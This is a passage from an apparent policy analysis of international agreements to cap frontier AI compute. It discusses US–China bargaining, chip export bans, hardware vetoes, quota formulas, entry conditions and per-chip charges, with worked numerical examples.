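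That answer works only if the two governments agree about who is ahead. Suppose winning a race is worth 2 and the race carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If both governments give the United States an 80 percent chance of winning and China 20 percent, the race is worth 1.44 to the United States and 0.36 to China. An agreement is worth 2 in total, compared with 1.8 for the race, so they can divide it in a way that suits both. China could offer concessions to bring the American share up to 1.44, an approach Aarne and Petrie also suggest. But if Washington believes its chance is 80 percent and Beijing believes its own is 50 percent, they expect 1.44 and 0.9 from a race. Those add up to 2.34, so no division of 2 can satisfy both.

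Optimism on both sides could therefore prevent a deal that accurate beliefs would allow. Even with the same optimism, a deal becomes possible again if evidence of danger convinces both governments that the chance of catastrophe is above 23 percent. Sharing evidence about how far behind China is would also help, although each side would suspect the other of exaggerating.

The model somewhat overstates how easy agreement is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, which makes racing more attractive than the formula implies. If losing were worth 0.5, the total value of a race with accurate beliefs would rise from 1.8 to 2.25, and the example would no longer allow a deal.

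Leaders who fear AI are not always willing to give up a lead. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow the pace of frontier development. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that he also thinks a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and considers wider global agreements unlikely.

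### Persuading or pressing states without a frontier industry

Most states have no chance of winning an AI race, so they weigh a treaty differently from the leading states. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all of them. They think many governments would sign once they understood the risks, and that the coalition could offer others security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It could impose economic sanctions on any that still refused.

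These methods change different terms in the participation constraint. Persuasion raises R, the gain a state sees in lower risk. Access and money raise T. Sanctions reduce o, the compute a state could have outside the treaty.

Persuasion has a limited effect on small states. A Kenyan minister could be convinced that AI might kill everyone and still conclude that Kenya's signature would not change the odds. Offering guaranteed computing time works better, because it is useful whatever a government believes about risk. Leading states could grant each country a minimum of 1,000 H100s, which is more than many small states have.

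Withholding chips would be the most powerful way to bring in states that cannot make their own. Under grandfathering, India would have 2 units inside the treaty and 4 outside. If every supplier refused to sell to outsiders, India's stock would stop at 2 units and then shrink as its chips wore out. India would then lose nothing by joining, even if it saw no danger in AI. The same would be true of the African Union and most of "everyone else". But this works only if China also refuses to sell, because otherwise outsiders could buy from China.

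The coalition would have good reason to act, because outsiders could profit from its limits on compute. If a treaty limited American companies to 72 units, they would pay to run chips elsewhere. At the $3,000 permit price, a state outside the treaty with spare electricity could charge them up to $513 million a year for each unit it hosted. That income could make staying out attractive to a state that expected little from joining.

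Climate economists disagree about how well trade measures can sustain a treaty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. Stopping all trade with a non-member would also hurt a government's own exporters, so the non-member may not believe the threat. Barrett favors separate but linked agreements, each covering particular gases.

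A chip ban is more credible than a general trade ban because it is narrower and the United States already restricts chip sales. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent, since it forbids members to trade the chemicals it controls with countries outside it, and every UN member eventually joined. Nuclear export controls are a less encouraging one. Supplier countries tightened their rules after India's 1974 test, but in 2008 they exempted India from the main restriction, although it had never joined the non-proliferation treaty. This suggests that a country with a large market may win an exemption if it holds out long enough.

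Pressure also affects how states behave after they join. A government that signed to get chips would have little interest in finding a hidden data centre on its own territory. Since the most dangerous violations would be secret, a treaty needs some willing cooperation from its smaller members, and access is a better way to get it than sanctions.

### Vetoes as leverage

Lagging states might have more bargaining power if leading states needed their approval to run AI chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss fitting the chips with a tamper-resistant processor that runs only the computations a shared set of rules allows. New rules would need digital signatures from some or all member states. If the old rules expired after a fixed time, a state whose signature was required could stop frontier development everywhere by refusing to sign. They suggest some people could see this as an advantage because it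 would let weaker states insist on safer development or a fairer distribution of benefits.

In the worked example, India would own only 2 units but hold a veto over 72 American ones. The veto would be worth far more to India than a larger quota, and for the same reason the United States would be very reluctant to grant it. India would gain this leverage only after the treaty was in force, so it would have to negotiate for the veto with the leverage it already had.

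Aarne and Petrie describe weaker versions that a leading state might accept. Rule changes could require a large majority of states rather than unanimity. If the rules expired, chips could fall back on a permanent set that allowed small-scale computing and ordinary use of AI, so that no state could shut down another's hospitals. But the number of signatories matters, because if two out of three approvers could decide, any two could join together against the third. Aarne and Petrie also think major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

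Aarne and Petrie think lagging states may prefer to use their military and economic leverage early, to insist on a lasting balance of power. If they instead let the leaders advance in return for a promise not to develop particular weapons, they could be far behind in technology and wealth by the time new weapons became possible. The Netherlands and Taiwan have a similar reason to act early, because their control of chip production will give them less leverage if others learn to do without them.

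### Mixed rules, entry conditions and reviews

Bringing in the states other than the United States and China would take fairly little compute. India and the African Union would need only 3 more units to have as much as they would without a treaty. If the other four parties supplied those units in proportion to their holdings, the United States would keep 69.8 units instead of 72. Giving every party except the United States as much as it would have without a treaty would leave the United States with 44 units, so anyone designing a mixed rule has to choose which parties to protect.

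One possible mix would start with partial grandfathering, setting aside 5 units each for India and the African Union, and divide future increases in the cap in proportion to population. If the parties raised the cap from 100 units to 120, the quotas would be as follows.

| Party | At the start | After the cap rises to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.8 | 65.6 |
| China | 9 | 12.4 |
| European Union | 4.5 | 5.5 |
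| India | 6.8 | 10.4 |
| African Union | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Everyone else | 9 | 16.4 |

No party would lose compute after the start, and the American share of the total would fall from 65 to 55 percent. Lagging states would gain each time the cap rose, so they would have a reason to want it to rise. That could be a problem, because the cap is supposed to rise only when AI has become safer.

Some benefits could stay outside the quotas. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for a joint international laboratory that would pool members' money and researchers. A state with one unit of compute could then take part in work that needed ten. But the laboratory would need a share of the cap, and the leading states would be letting other members' scientists see their methods up close.

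Entry conditions can remove a state's fear of being the only one to hold back. A treaty might take effect only when the United States, China and states with half of the remaining compute had ratified it. If either power refused, there would be no treaty, so each would gain the treaty's whole reduction in risk by joining. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar condition and took effect after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it.

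A treaty may never take effect if it requires ratification by too many specific states. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests names 44 states that must ratify it, and it has still not entered into force. Strict entry conditions also give the last holdout a lot of power. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by states responsible for 55 percent of rich countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States withdrew its support, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia, which did not ratify until 2004.

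Reviews could make unequal shares easier to accept, because a state might accept a poor quota for two years but reject it for twenty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. He found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed defined when their purpose would be complete. The treaties mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

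Finke would let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He worries mainly that a non-member might buy enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and catch up with the leaders. The fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build, so members would need that long to respond. Four months is short notice for an international agreement, but at the present rate the world's compute would still grow by half in that time. Finke thinks reputation would be members' main reason to comply if no hardware could stop violations.

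Reviews would reopen the dispute over shares. If the new quotas depended on current capacity, states would again rush to build, this time power stations and chip factories. Finke notes that developers who expected the limits to end would also use the wait to prepare. It would be safer to agree at the start on a formula for later shares, based on something governments cannot quickly change, such as population.

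None of these provisions greatly reduces the American figure of 72 or more. A mixed rule can make it easier to bring in India and the African Union, and a chip ban can bring in most other states with almost no difficulty. But the United States would join only if it saw the danger as serious, thought its lead was fragile, or received something else it wanted. The other parties could offer it trade concessions or money, although poorer states would then be paying the richest one to make the world safer.

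### Bargaining over one number instead of many

The economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argue that countries should not bargain over many national quotas. They make this case about climate, most fully in *Global Carbon Pricing* (2017), a book they edited with the physicist David MacKay. When countries negotiate quantities, each argues for its own number, because it gains the whole benefit of a larger quota while everyone shares the harm. No single division seems natural, since rich countries reject equal shares per person and poor countries reject quotas based on past emissions. Negotiations therefore end with each country choosing its own target, as they did in the Paris Agreement.

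Cramton and his coauthors propose a common minimum carbon price, which each country accepts on condition that the others do too. A lower price would apply to everyone, so a country that argues for one would lose some of the benefit of the others' restraint. Each government keeps the revenue it collects, and a fund pays poorer countries to take part.

The compute equivalent would be a yearly charge on every AI chip. At $3,000 for each H100-equivalent, the American government would collect about $37 billion a year from chips on its territory and keep all of it. If quotas were equal per person and tradable, the United States would pay other states almost as much, so the Senate would find the charge much easier to accept.

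However, a charge would not limit total compute. It would add 40 percent to the yearly cost of a chip, and a company that hoped to win a race would pay it. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that regulators should prefer a limit on quantity when a small excess could cause great harm, and dangerous AI training fits that description. A government could also return the money to its companies as subsidies, and a charge on its own military data centres would have no effect, because it would be paying itself.

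Defenders of quotas can also reply that a formula reduces many numbers to a few. If quotas were based on a mix of existing compute and population, for example, governments would have to agree only on w, the weight given to existing compute. This only partly answers the criticism, because diplomats could calculate exactly how much compute their country would gain or lose from any change in w. The United States would get 4 + 68w units and India 18 − 16w. Unlike a common price, w also puts the parties in direct conflict, since raising it gives the United States more and India less.

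The criticism is therefore strong against a list of national numbers and still fairly strong against a formula. It hardly applies to a training threshold, which already has the feature that Cramton and his coauthors want, because a state that argued for a higher threshold would be raising it for its rivals as well. If inspectors can verify compliance with the threshold, governments could agree on it first and postpone quotas. They would then need to divide compute only if they came to doubt they could catch a large secret training run in time.
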